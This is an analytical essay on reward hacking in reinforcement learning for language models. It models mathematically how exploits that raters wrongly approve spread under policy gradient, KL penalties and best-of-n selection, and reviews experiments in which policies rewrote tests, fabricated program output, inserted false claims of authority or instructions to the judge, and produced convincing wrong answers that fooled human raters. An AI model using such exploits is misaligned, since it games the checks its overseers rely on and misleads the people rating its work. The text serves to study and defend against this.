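Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, contrasts AI training with computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon becomes nearly useless, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argues that a training technique that instils good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the technique.

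Pope argued that the laws of training are "not 'thinking back'". A commenter on Pope's post agreed that training is not an adversary but objected that it is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well. They agreed on how training works but disagreed about how much that matters for safety.

The commenter's argument is stronger for raters. Suppose the raters misjudge only 1% of the starting policy's answers, because that 1% is an exploit they always approve. If honest attempts earn a reward of 0.2, training makes the exploit more common until it accounts for most answers. The raters then misjudge most answers, although neither they nor the exploit has changed. Pope's 99% refers to how often a technique produces good values, and it may hold for that. A rater's accuracy on the starting policy is different, because training favours the answers that the rater wrongly approves.

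Turner and Pope are still right about exploits that the policy never samples. The no-deterrence argument applies to those exploits only if something leads the policy to sample them, and random variation in its answers may not be enough.

A policy that thinks about its reward might respond to the cost of an exploit. In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern gives the example of a network with no memory that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. It learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that can see its past rewards switches after perhaps five failures, without further training. The same kind of algorithm trained both networks, and it does no planning. So a policy may seek reward even if the algorithm that trained it does not plan.

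Language models can take in instructions and feedback, so they are closer to the second network. OpenAI reported in 2026 that several leading models, partway through training, reasoned unprompted about what would satisfy their grader. In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that the cheating seen so far is "basically pure specification gaming", meaning that models meet the letter of a task but miss its purpose, which they can do without aiming for reward.

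An exploit gains probability if its acceptance rate is above the threshold *h*, whether the policy found it by chance or by reasoning about the raters. Reasoning could still raise the policy's propensity to produce the exploit, because a policy that works out what its raters overlook can produce on its first attempt an exploit that random sampling might not find in a million attempts.

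## How rarity delays an exploit and what a penalty for drift adds

An exploit whose acceptance rate *f* is above the honest reward *h* will spread if training lasts long enough. If the policy rarely produces the exploit, the spread may take longer than the developer is willing to train.

### The time to takeover

Take a softmax policy that starts almost wholly honest and produces the exploit with a small probability *p*. The exploit's score rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(*f* − *h*), which is about *p*(*f* − *h*) while the exploit is rare. A rising score increases the probability in proportion to its current size, so the probability itself grows at the rate

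$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx p^2 (f-h)$$

Rarity therefore counts twice. The policy seldom samples the exploit, so training seldom reinforces it, and each reinforcement adds only a little to a small probability. If the exploit starts at probability *p*₀, the solution is

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p(t)} = (f-h)\,t$$

and the exploit takes over after a time of about 1/(*p*₀(*f* − *h*)). One unit of time here is one update with a step size of 1, or a hundred updates with a step size of 0.01.

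Suppose the exploit starts at 1% on hard prompts, where *h* is 0.2. If raters accept it 60% of the time, it takes over in about 250 units. If better raters accept it 30% of the time, it needs about 1,000. Keeping the terms that the approximation drops gives 270 and 1,080 units for the exploit to reach half of all answers. (Both figures assume that honest attempts are spread over many different answers. With only one honest answer, both times halve.)

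The exploit stays rare for most of that time. In the faster case, it takes 125 units to go from 1% to 2% and about as long again to go from 2% to a majority, so a developer who checked the run halfway through would find it in 2% of answers.

Competition from other answers can lengthen the delay. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example with three answers whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the worst starts with a probability of 94%. If the best answer starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy soon settles on the best. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first favors the second-best answer and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a worse case, a task with many steps where the best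 action's score keeps falling through a long first stage. The mathematics is the same whether the rare, high-reward answer is an exploit or a correct solution, so rarity delays both.

### Updates that rarity slows less

Other update rules are less sensitive to rarity. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how much it changes the parameters. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) relate such updates to an equation from evolutionary game theory. In that equation a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to the share and to its advantage over the average:

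$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(f-h)$$

This has one factor of *p* fewer, so the exploit's odds grow exponentially. The exploit reaches half of all answers after about ln(1/*p*₀)/(*f* − *h*), or 11.5 units for a gap of 0.4 and 46 for a gap of 0.1. The two methods take steps of different sizes, so these units can't be compared with the earlier ones, but the patterns can. Cutting the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 quadruples the delay under either rule. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer multiplies the delay by a hundred under the plain rule but only doubles it under the natural one.

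Hennes and colleagues show the difference in a coin-matching game whose opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and then tails. By the switch, plain policy gradient has made tails so rare that it is slow to bring tails back. An exploit that training has suppressed on easy prompts would be similarly slow to return when the developer moves to harder ones.

The logarithmic delay holds only on average. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that an update of this kind has to correct for how rarely each answer comes up when it works from samples. For an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000, the correction multiplies the push by 10,000, but the exploit gets no push until the policy samples it. The correction cancels out in plain policy gradient, so its updates are less noisy.

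A language model matches neither rule exactly, because its answers share parameters and its optimiser rescales the steps. But in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to *exposure*, the propensity times the acceptance rate. This relationship is closer to the plain rule.

### Exploits the policy never samples

In the equations above, an exploit can grow from any starting probability, however small, but a real run samples finitely many answers and may never produce a very rare exploit. In *n* samples from an unchanged policy, the expected number of approved exploits is *npf*, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−*npf*).

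If the policy produces an exploit once in a million answers and raters accept it half the time, a run of 76,800 samples, the size Lyu and colleagues used, has about a 4% chance of rewarding it even once. A run a hundred times as large has a 98% chance. If raters accepted the exploit only 10% of the time, the larger run's chance would fall to 54%. A single reward is far from enough for the exploit to take over the policy, but training can't start reinforcing the exploit without one.

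Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, for a simplified language model in which each prompt has one rewarded answer. The number of ratings that policy gradient needs grows in inverse proportion to the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and no other method that rates only finished answers can do much better. If the starting model is barely more likely to give the answer than random word choice, the number of ratings can grow exponentially with the answer's length. They write about correct answers, but their proof requires only that the answer be rewarded.

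They also find that the exponential growth disappears if the reward covers each step as the model writes it. This helps the model learn correct solutions, but it could also help it learn exploits. Suppose an exploit needs ten choices in a row, each with a 10% chance. The policy would produce the full exploit once in ten billion answers. If raters approved each step separately, the policy could learn one choice at a time, using about ten samples for each.

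### When a delay is as good as prevention

Because only the developer's budget limits search, a delay longer than the training run prevents the takeover.

Suppose the run in the example above lasts 500 units. With the original raters, the exploit takes over about halfway through. With the better raters, the run ends with the exploit at about 2%. The better raters haven't changed the direction of training, but the result of this run is nearly the same as if they had.

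The delay also allows the honest reward to rise above the exploit's acceptance rate. After that, further training makes the exploit rarer.

If the honest reward does not rise, the protection works only if the run is short. Extending the run from 500 units to 1,100 would let the exploit become dominant. Training in several rounds has the same effect, because a policy that ends one round with the exploit at 2% starts the next with half the delay gone. Larger batches give very rare exploits more chances to appear.

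Rarity may delay the exploit least in the most capable models. A model that writes more convincing wrong answers, or works out what its raters overlook, produces the exploit more often from the start. Under the plain rule, a tenfold rise in this propensity cuts the delay by a factor of ten, given the same raters and the same length of run. A developer who tested a set of raters on last year's model therefore can't assume the delay will be as long for this year's.

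### A penalty that changes the outcome

With delay alone, an exploit above the threshold still takes over eventually. A KL penalty, which charges the policy beta times its divergence from its starting distribution π₀, can change where training ends up. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out the policy that best balances reward against this charge:

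$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/beta), and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to one. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes, this is the only optimum. For an exploit competing with honest attempts, it means that

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{(f-h)/\beta}$$

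If beta is 0.05 and the starting odds are 1 to 100, a gap of 0.4 between *f* and *h* gives a multiplier of e⁸, or about 2,980. The final odds are about 30 to 1, so the exploit makes up 97% of the final policy. With a gap of 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and the exploit makes up 7%.

With the penalty, the better raters from the earlier example hold the exploit at 7% however long training lasts, instead of only delaying it. Each further cut in how often raters accept the exploit lowers that share. The penalty works because it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Practice makes an exploit easier to produce, but the penalty on each further use grows as the exploit becomes more common.

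The calculation treats an honest attempt as a single option worth *h*, but the true optimum would also favour correct attempts over incorrect ones. If one attempt in five is correct and earns 1, the formula gives nearly all the probability to correct answers and well under 0.01% to the exploit, even with a gap of 0.4. A policy can reach this optimum only by learning to solve the problems, so the 97% applies to a policy that has not learned to solve them.

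### What rarity is worth under the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues also work out when two answers end up equally likely. An exploit that starts *k* times rarer than honest attempts becomes as likely as they are if its reward advantage is beta times ln *k*, where beta is the strength of the penalty. The table gives that advantage for several values of beta.

| Beta | Advantage needed at starting odds of 1 to 100 | Advantage needed at 1 to 1,000,000 |
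|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

An exploit's rarity affects when it spreads much more than how far it spreads in the end. Without a penalty, making an exploit ten times rarer would make its takeover ten times slower. At the strongest penalty in the table, the same change limits its final spread only as much as lowering its reward by 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12.

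GX-Chen and colleagues describe a beta of 0.001 as commonly used. At that penalty strength, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by more than 10⁴³, so almost no starting probability is low enough to keep an exploit rare.

A strong penalty can keep some exploits from taking over the final policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no advantage exceeds 1, so with beta at 0.05 an exploit that starts rarer than about one in 485 million cannot reach half of the final policy, even if raters always approve it. An exploit is a kind of answer, so its starting probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible wordings. That sum can be above the threshold even though single answers are often far below it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the probabilities of whole sequences as sometimes "astronomically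 small".

### Selecting answers without training

Developers can use ratings without updating the policy. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy answers the same prompt *n* times and the developer keeps the answer that raters like best. If an answer contains the exploit with probability *p* and raters accept the exploit with probability *f*, finding an approved exploit takes 1/(*pf*) samples on average. With *p* at 1%, that is about 170 samples when *f* is 60% and about 330 when *f* is 30%. Because the policy doesn't change, finding one exploit does not make the next easier to find.

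If raters only approve or reject, and the developer picks at random among the approved answers, the chance that the pick is an exploit is

$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)h}$$

With *h* at 0.2, this is about 3% for the original raters and 1.5% for the better ones. Drawing more samples does not raise either figure. On a problem the policy cannot solve, however, *h* is zero, so every approved answer is an exploit, and one will appear if *n* is large enough.

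The growth returns if the developer trains the policy to imitate the selected answers and then repeats the process. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by *f*/*h*. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, the exploit accounts for most answers after five rounds when *f*/*h* is 3 and after twelve when it is 1.5.

### Reward errors with no ceiling

Approval has a maximum value of 1, but a learned reward model's score may have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely in that case. They write the score as true usefulness plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

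When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than that model. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that gives an answer with an error of at least 1,000 one time in a hundred adds at least 10 to its average score, with a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer with an error of at least a million one time in 100,000, it still adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The more extreme the exploit, the less often the policy has to use it, so nearly all its answers stay the same.

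This isn't possible with light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above *t* falls as e^(−*t*), a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 at either scale. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimal policy's usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They get similar results for keeping only answers that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-*n*. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors leave the selected answers no more useful than average.

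The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, with a divergence of about 13. Even with a beta of 0.05, the penalty would be more than thirty times the gain. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

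Raters who only approve or reject give a bounded reward, which prevents the catastrophic case, so the theorem about that case does not apply to them. Ordinary exploits can still take over, and one with a bounded reward accounted for 97% of the final policy. The reassuring theorem does not cover exploits, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to usefulness, and an exploit is by definition an answer that gets high approval because raters missed a failure.

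### Penalties in current training

This deterrence depends on whether developers use the penalty in practice. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first team to apply RLHF to language models adjusted the penalty's weight, beta, during training to keep the divergence near a target, while open-instruct, a current open training library, uses a fixed beta of 0.05. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls KL regularisation ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models.

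Research papers from 2026 differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) sets beta, the penalty's weight, to 0.04, while *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) set it to zero. Lambert's course slides on large reasoning models list DeepSeek-R1 as keeping a version of the penalty, and Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and several others as dropping it. The GLM-5 team wrote of their 2026 model that "we remove the KL regularization term to accelerate RL improvement". The report on Kimi K3, another recent model, does not mention KL in its training objective. These examples mostly concern tasks with checkable answers, where developers have less reason to worry that the model will fool a rater.

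The drawback of the penalty is that it holds back a rare correct solution as strongly as a rare exploit. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising beta to 0.04 in maths training delayed a collapse of the policy but gave much lower accuracy than the method the paper proposes. Weaker penalties hold back correct solutions less, but they also limit drift less. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded models for their own confidence, a beta of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

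Some training code also applies a different penalty from the one in the formula. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's usual penalty does not optimise the intended objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may measure the divergence in the opposite direction. A penalty in that direction mainly discourages a policy from abandoning its old answers, and does much less to discourage new ones. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the exploit in the example would get 88% of the final policy with a gap of 0.4. With a gap of 0.1 it would still get 51%, compared with 7% under the standard penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. For yes-or-no verdicts the standard deviation is about 0.5 at most, so the division at least roughly doubles the reward gap while leaving beta unchanged.

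The effect of a drift penalty also depends on the reference from which drift is measured. The GRPO runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) that train from scratch use a beta of 0.04 and measure drift from a recent snapshot of the policy. Without the penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse. But a reference that moves with the policy limits only how fast the policy changes, so it can slow an exploit but doesn't limit how far the exploit spreads.

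## Training runs against judges with known flaws

To test these predictions, experimenters need a rater with known flaws and a separate, reliable way to check answers. They usually choose an automated judge and a task such as arithmetic or short programs, where a program can compute the oracle reward. They train the policy only on the judge's ratings. If those ratings keep rising while the oracle reward falls, the policy is exploiting the judge.

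### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can train a policy against an imperfect reward model before the policy gets worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. Its verdicts trained smaller reward models, which in turn trained the policies. As training went on, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. The team fitted the large model's score with

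$$\text{true score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, which moves the peak further out. If α/β were 3, for example, the peak would be at a distance of about 7.4, and cutting β by a quarter would move it to about 20. But the score turns down eventually for any β above zero, so on this formula a better reward model raises the cost of exploitation without removing it.

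The KL penalty helped less here than theory might suggest. Policies that had moved equally far from their starting point had about the same true score with or without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall has since been found in methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

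In this experiment, the large model's verdicts counted as the truth, so the only measurable errors were the small models' errors in imitating them. The experiment did not cover mistakes by the raters themselves, and Gao and colleagues called this its main limitation.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Some later experiments suggest that a judge's mistakes do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. When they reversed the results of every answer to a prompt 20% of the time, the final score stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the margin of error allows for a loss of almost three points. Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage, lowering the best score by 3.6 points even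 at a rate of 10%.

As in the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, these errors were random, so the policy had no trick to learn. The same team also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 in clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's score kept rising. The team did only one run with each judge.

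In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to add and subtract decimals, using a judge that was correct except that it also approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the policy learned to start with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote imitation code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report final accuracies of 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the language name, compared with 85.6% with a correct judge.

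They also report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The threshold implies this result for a task the policy can learn. Honest attempts started at about 20% correct and, with a correct judge, rose well past 50%. At that point, an exploit accepted half the time earns less reward than honest work. This is only one trigger on one easy task, but lowering the acceptance rate was enough to keep the policy from using the exploit, without removing it.

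However, a stricter judge does not always help. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a judge that accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. They then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the true value or only the part below. The new judge made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the remaining errors all pushed it in the same direction.

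Other errors depend on the problem, which the policy cannot choose. In their review, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete test suites passed some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but the false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems did not change. They conclude that a judge's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. An improvement that mainly reduces a rater's random errors would therefore do little to prevent exploits.

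### Which exploit takes hold first

Real judges have many flaws at once. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit, using 14 families of known tricks, none of which contains a solution to the maths problem. The tricks range from stray punctuation and gibberish to instructions addressed to the judge and confident claims that the answer is right.

Their policy almost never produced exploits on its own, so the team first trained it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each family of exploits made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every family had each share once. They then measured each exploit's propensity from 4,000 sampled answers and its acceptance rate on 471 problems. They multiplied the two to get its exposure, which they recorded before the main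 training began.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained all three versions on hard and on easy problems, for 24 runs, and three more judges trained them on hard problems only. The last three runs were controls without seeded exploits. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, with no KL penalty. The team counted an exploit as having taken hold when its approved wrong answers rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

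Exploits took hold in 12 of the main runs. For each measure, the table shows how often the highest-ranked exploit was the first to take hold. These counts include ten follow-up runs.

| Measure | Main runs (12) | Runs seeded with two exploits (6) | Runs with one exploit blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the main runs, the winning exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. For the runs with two exploits, the team chose pairs in which one exploit had the higher acceptance rate and the other had the higher propensity. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the winning exploit less often than the other exploit (61% versus 90%, or 69% versus 86%), but the policy produced it about four to six times as often. In the other two, the policy produced the winning exploit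 less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

Doubling an exploit's exposure also roughly halved the number of training steps before it took hold, by which point the judge had approved between 234 and 804 examples of it. If a better judge accepted an exploit half as often, the exploit would therefore need about twice as many steps to take hold, unless another exploit did so first. No person rated any of these answers, and the judges stayed the same throughout. Human raters might begin to notice an empty claim after approving it 234 times.

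The seeding makes it hard to say how long exploitation would take in ordinary training. Extending the team's fitted curve to the unseeded policy gives more than 10,000 steps, even with a judge that approved every exploit. The team observed only 300 steps, so this is a long extrapolation, and it applies to one small model and a fixed list of tricks. Other policies have found exploits without seeding. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against another judge, each with a different random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps.

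### Why exploitation began only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues defined hard problems as those the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems as those it solved five to seven times. In each of twelve pairs of runs, one run used hard problems, the other used easy ones, and nothing else differed. An exploit took hold in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy problems.

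Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the exploits on easy and hard problems alike. But they accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on the hard problems, against 61% to 67% on the easy ones. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so an approved exploit had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

At these rates, an exploit also needs a higher acceptance rate to gain on easy problems than on hard ones. An exploit that the judge accepts half the time gains only on the hard problems, while one that it accepts 90% of the time gains on both, but about three times as much per sample on the hard ones. This may be why even exploits that the judge usually accepted did not take hold on easy problems within 300 steps.

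The team tested this idea with a second score, the exploit's acceptance rate minus the judge's average acceptance rate. In the 24 core runs, exposure correctly ranked pairs of exploits, one that took hold and one that did not, 97.4% of the time, and the second score did so 99.3% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the easy problems. This supports the threshold, but the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two collections, and the team did not train on either collection alone.

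### Blocking one exploit

Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch in four follow-up runs. They repeated earlier runs with the same policy and judge but added a rule that rejected one family of exploits outright.

In two runs, the researchers blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate. The same exploit still won in training as before, because it was not the one they had blocked. A developer who tested only the judge would have chosen to block the same exploit the researchers did.

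In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that had previously won. With one judge, the exploit with the next-highest exposure took over, as they had predicted. With the other, the fake system notice had the next-highest exposure, but its acceptance rate was barely above the average for ordinary answers, and it did not spread. A false claim of authority, third in exposure, took over instead.

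Blocking the winner delayed exploitation by 10 steps (2,560 answers) in one run and 20 steps (5,120 answers) in the other, out of 76,800 answers per run. These figures are approximate because the team checked for exploitation only every 10 steps.

The delays were probably short because each policy had learned 13 other exploits during seeding, so a replacement was already common when the team blocked the dominant one. If the next exploit had been a hundred times rarer, the same patch might have protected the whole run. The experiment shows that blocking one exploit can shift training to another, but not how long a patch will delay that shift in ordinary training.

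### Later takeovers

A later exploit can replace the first one to take hold. In one run, a claim of authority that the judge accepted 61% of the time took hold at step 50. An unsupported explanation that the judge accepted 90% of the time took hold at step 70 and had replaced the claim of authority by the end of the run, even though it started with only about a quarter of the exposure.

This happened in six runs, and each time the later exploit had the higher acceptance rate. Once most of the policy's answers use one exploit, any other answer has to beat that exploit's acceptance rate.

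A better-accepted exploit can gain from its higher acceptance rate only if it still appears in the policy's answers. In a second run with the same pair, the unsupported explanation disappeared before its acceptance rate could have an effect, and the claim of authority remained. Exposure therefore predicts the start of exploitation better than its later course. In runs much longer than 300 steps, acceptance rates may matter more.

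### Accurate judges and robust judges

One of the seven judges was a version of another that developers had trained further to check maths answers. It was more accurate than the original on a balanced set of the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet an exploit took hold in all three of its runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. This happened because it accepted two of the exploits on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because the policy's ordinary answers contained almost no exploits. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had earlier found the same pattern with the same two judges.

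Another judge never led to exploitation in its six runs. It was the smallest of the seven, with half a billion parameters, and accepted no exploit on more than 0.4% of problems. If an exploit made up 4% of the policy's answers, this judge would approve only about 12 examples in a run, far fewer than the 234 approved before the quickest takeover. Exploits also earned far less reward than honest work, so more training would have made them rarer. For these 14 families, using this judge came close to removing the exploits. But the team did not search for new exploits against it, and it had a great advantage over people who judge essays because it was given the correct answer.

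Its accuracy, 98.5%, would not have singled it out. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 98.7%, and policies exploited it.

Newer judges have fewer of these flaws. A 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted essentially only one of the 14 exploits, but it accepted that exploit on 84.7% of problems. A still newer model from the same series accepted no exploit on more than 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against this last model because they calculated that the known exploits would earn too few rewards.

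### Judges of open-ended answers

Where answers have no single correct form, a judge often scores them against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weaker and a stronger judge of this kind, using a panel of leading models as the reference. It measures what share of the points a policy newly gained during training were undeserved. For medical questions, Gupta and Joshi report that this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one, with no upward trend. The panel can be wrong too, so it may have missed some of the same exploits as the judge.

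Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to a rubric judge. In each of eight runs, an answer earned an extra half point if it had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed layout or praise for the answer itself. The 4-billion-parameter policy exploited six of the eight flaws, starting between step 68 and step 478.

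Much of the difference depended on whether a feature tended to appear in good answers. Blessings were about as common in good answers to health questions as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and exploitation took 460 steps on health questions and 478 on a test of following instructions. A policy that is learning to answer well tends to drop habits that go with bad answers, so the rest of the training works against an exploit of that kind. The team suspects that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to find.

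In these runs, an exploit that was hard to carry out still spread, but more slowly. When asked directly, the policy produced the required layout in only 66% of attempts, against at least 95% for the other features. Once exploitation had begun, the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, and a larger bonus barely changed that. The other features spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps.

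The design made deterrence unlikely because the self-praise bonus was added to the ordinary score, so an answer could earn both by being useful and praising itself. Quality still suffered, with the policy scoring 36.1 on a health benchmark after training with the bonus, compared with 47.4 after training without it and 42.8 before training.

### Learned cheating and what it pays

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural account of how an exploit becomes common enough to spread. Its policies had to combine given numbers to reach a target by filling in one program file, which a second file then tested. The policies could edit both files, so they could either solve the puzzle or change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passed.

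Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The team then trained the other six on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to, and they stayed in the data because the team kept every solution that passed the test. When the six models then went through reinforcement learning, two of them cheated in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

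The examples also affected how the models cheated. One of the prepared models almost always rewrote the test, whereas one that had learned to cheat by itself changed the target. When the team removed the cheating examples before training, the model's tendency to cheat was low enough that cheating stayed near zero for the length of the reinforcement learning run, even though the model could still edit the test file and pass by rewriting the test.

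In a separate experiment, the team varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. One small Llama model cheated in about 80% of answers at shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the share affected only how soon this happened. A Qwen model of similar size cheated in about 19% of answers at a 5% share and in roughly half at the higher shares. Such differences between model families matter because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, so there is little evidence about much larger models.

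Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether penalties deter cheating. One of the models prepared on the worked solutions had ended up cheating in 96% of its answers after reinforcement learning with no penalty. They repeated that training in three separate runs, giving 1 point for an honest solution and cutting the reward for cheating to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so cheating still earned more than failing. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones reduced it more. Honest performance recovered and kept improving.

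Even the smallest penalty could work because the policy could learn to solve the puzzles, and on a puzzle it solves reliably, honest work earns more than 0.75. The penalty also relied on perfect detection. Every cheat in this task changes a file, so a simple file comparison catches it, but no such check exists for an essay with a convincing mistake.

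## Studies of people rating with critiques, training and more time

When no program can check an answer, its rating depends on what the rater notices. Researchers have measured how often people approve wrong answers, and how critiques, practice and extra time change that rate. Most used a fixed set of answers to estimate *f*, the acceptance rate. Whether an exploit spreads also depends on *h*, the honest reward, and on which wrong answers the policy shifts to once its raters improve.

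### The same raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a policy's answers from before and after preference training, without telling them which were which. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story. They saw the story, two possible answers, and the policy's choice with an argument for it. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program.

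| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Yet nine of the ten programmers made more errors when rating those programs.

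After training, the policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, but it was easier to read and the reviewer rejected it. In the story task, the trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable.

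This could happen without any change in the raters, because training moved the policy towards the kinds of wrong answers they already tended to approve.

### Training on the oracle reward

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the same policies on the oracle reward and had people judge the output on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the ordinary training rewards.

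An oracle reward brings *f* to zero for every exploit, so this condition is the closest the study comes to removal. The result suggests that the policies became misleading because of what the ordinary rewards reinforced, not because reinforcement learning always has that effect. It also shows that human approval can be a poor guide, since a developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the policies trained on the flawed rewards.

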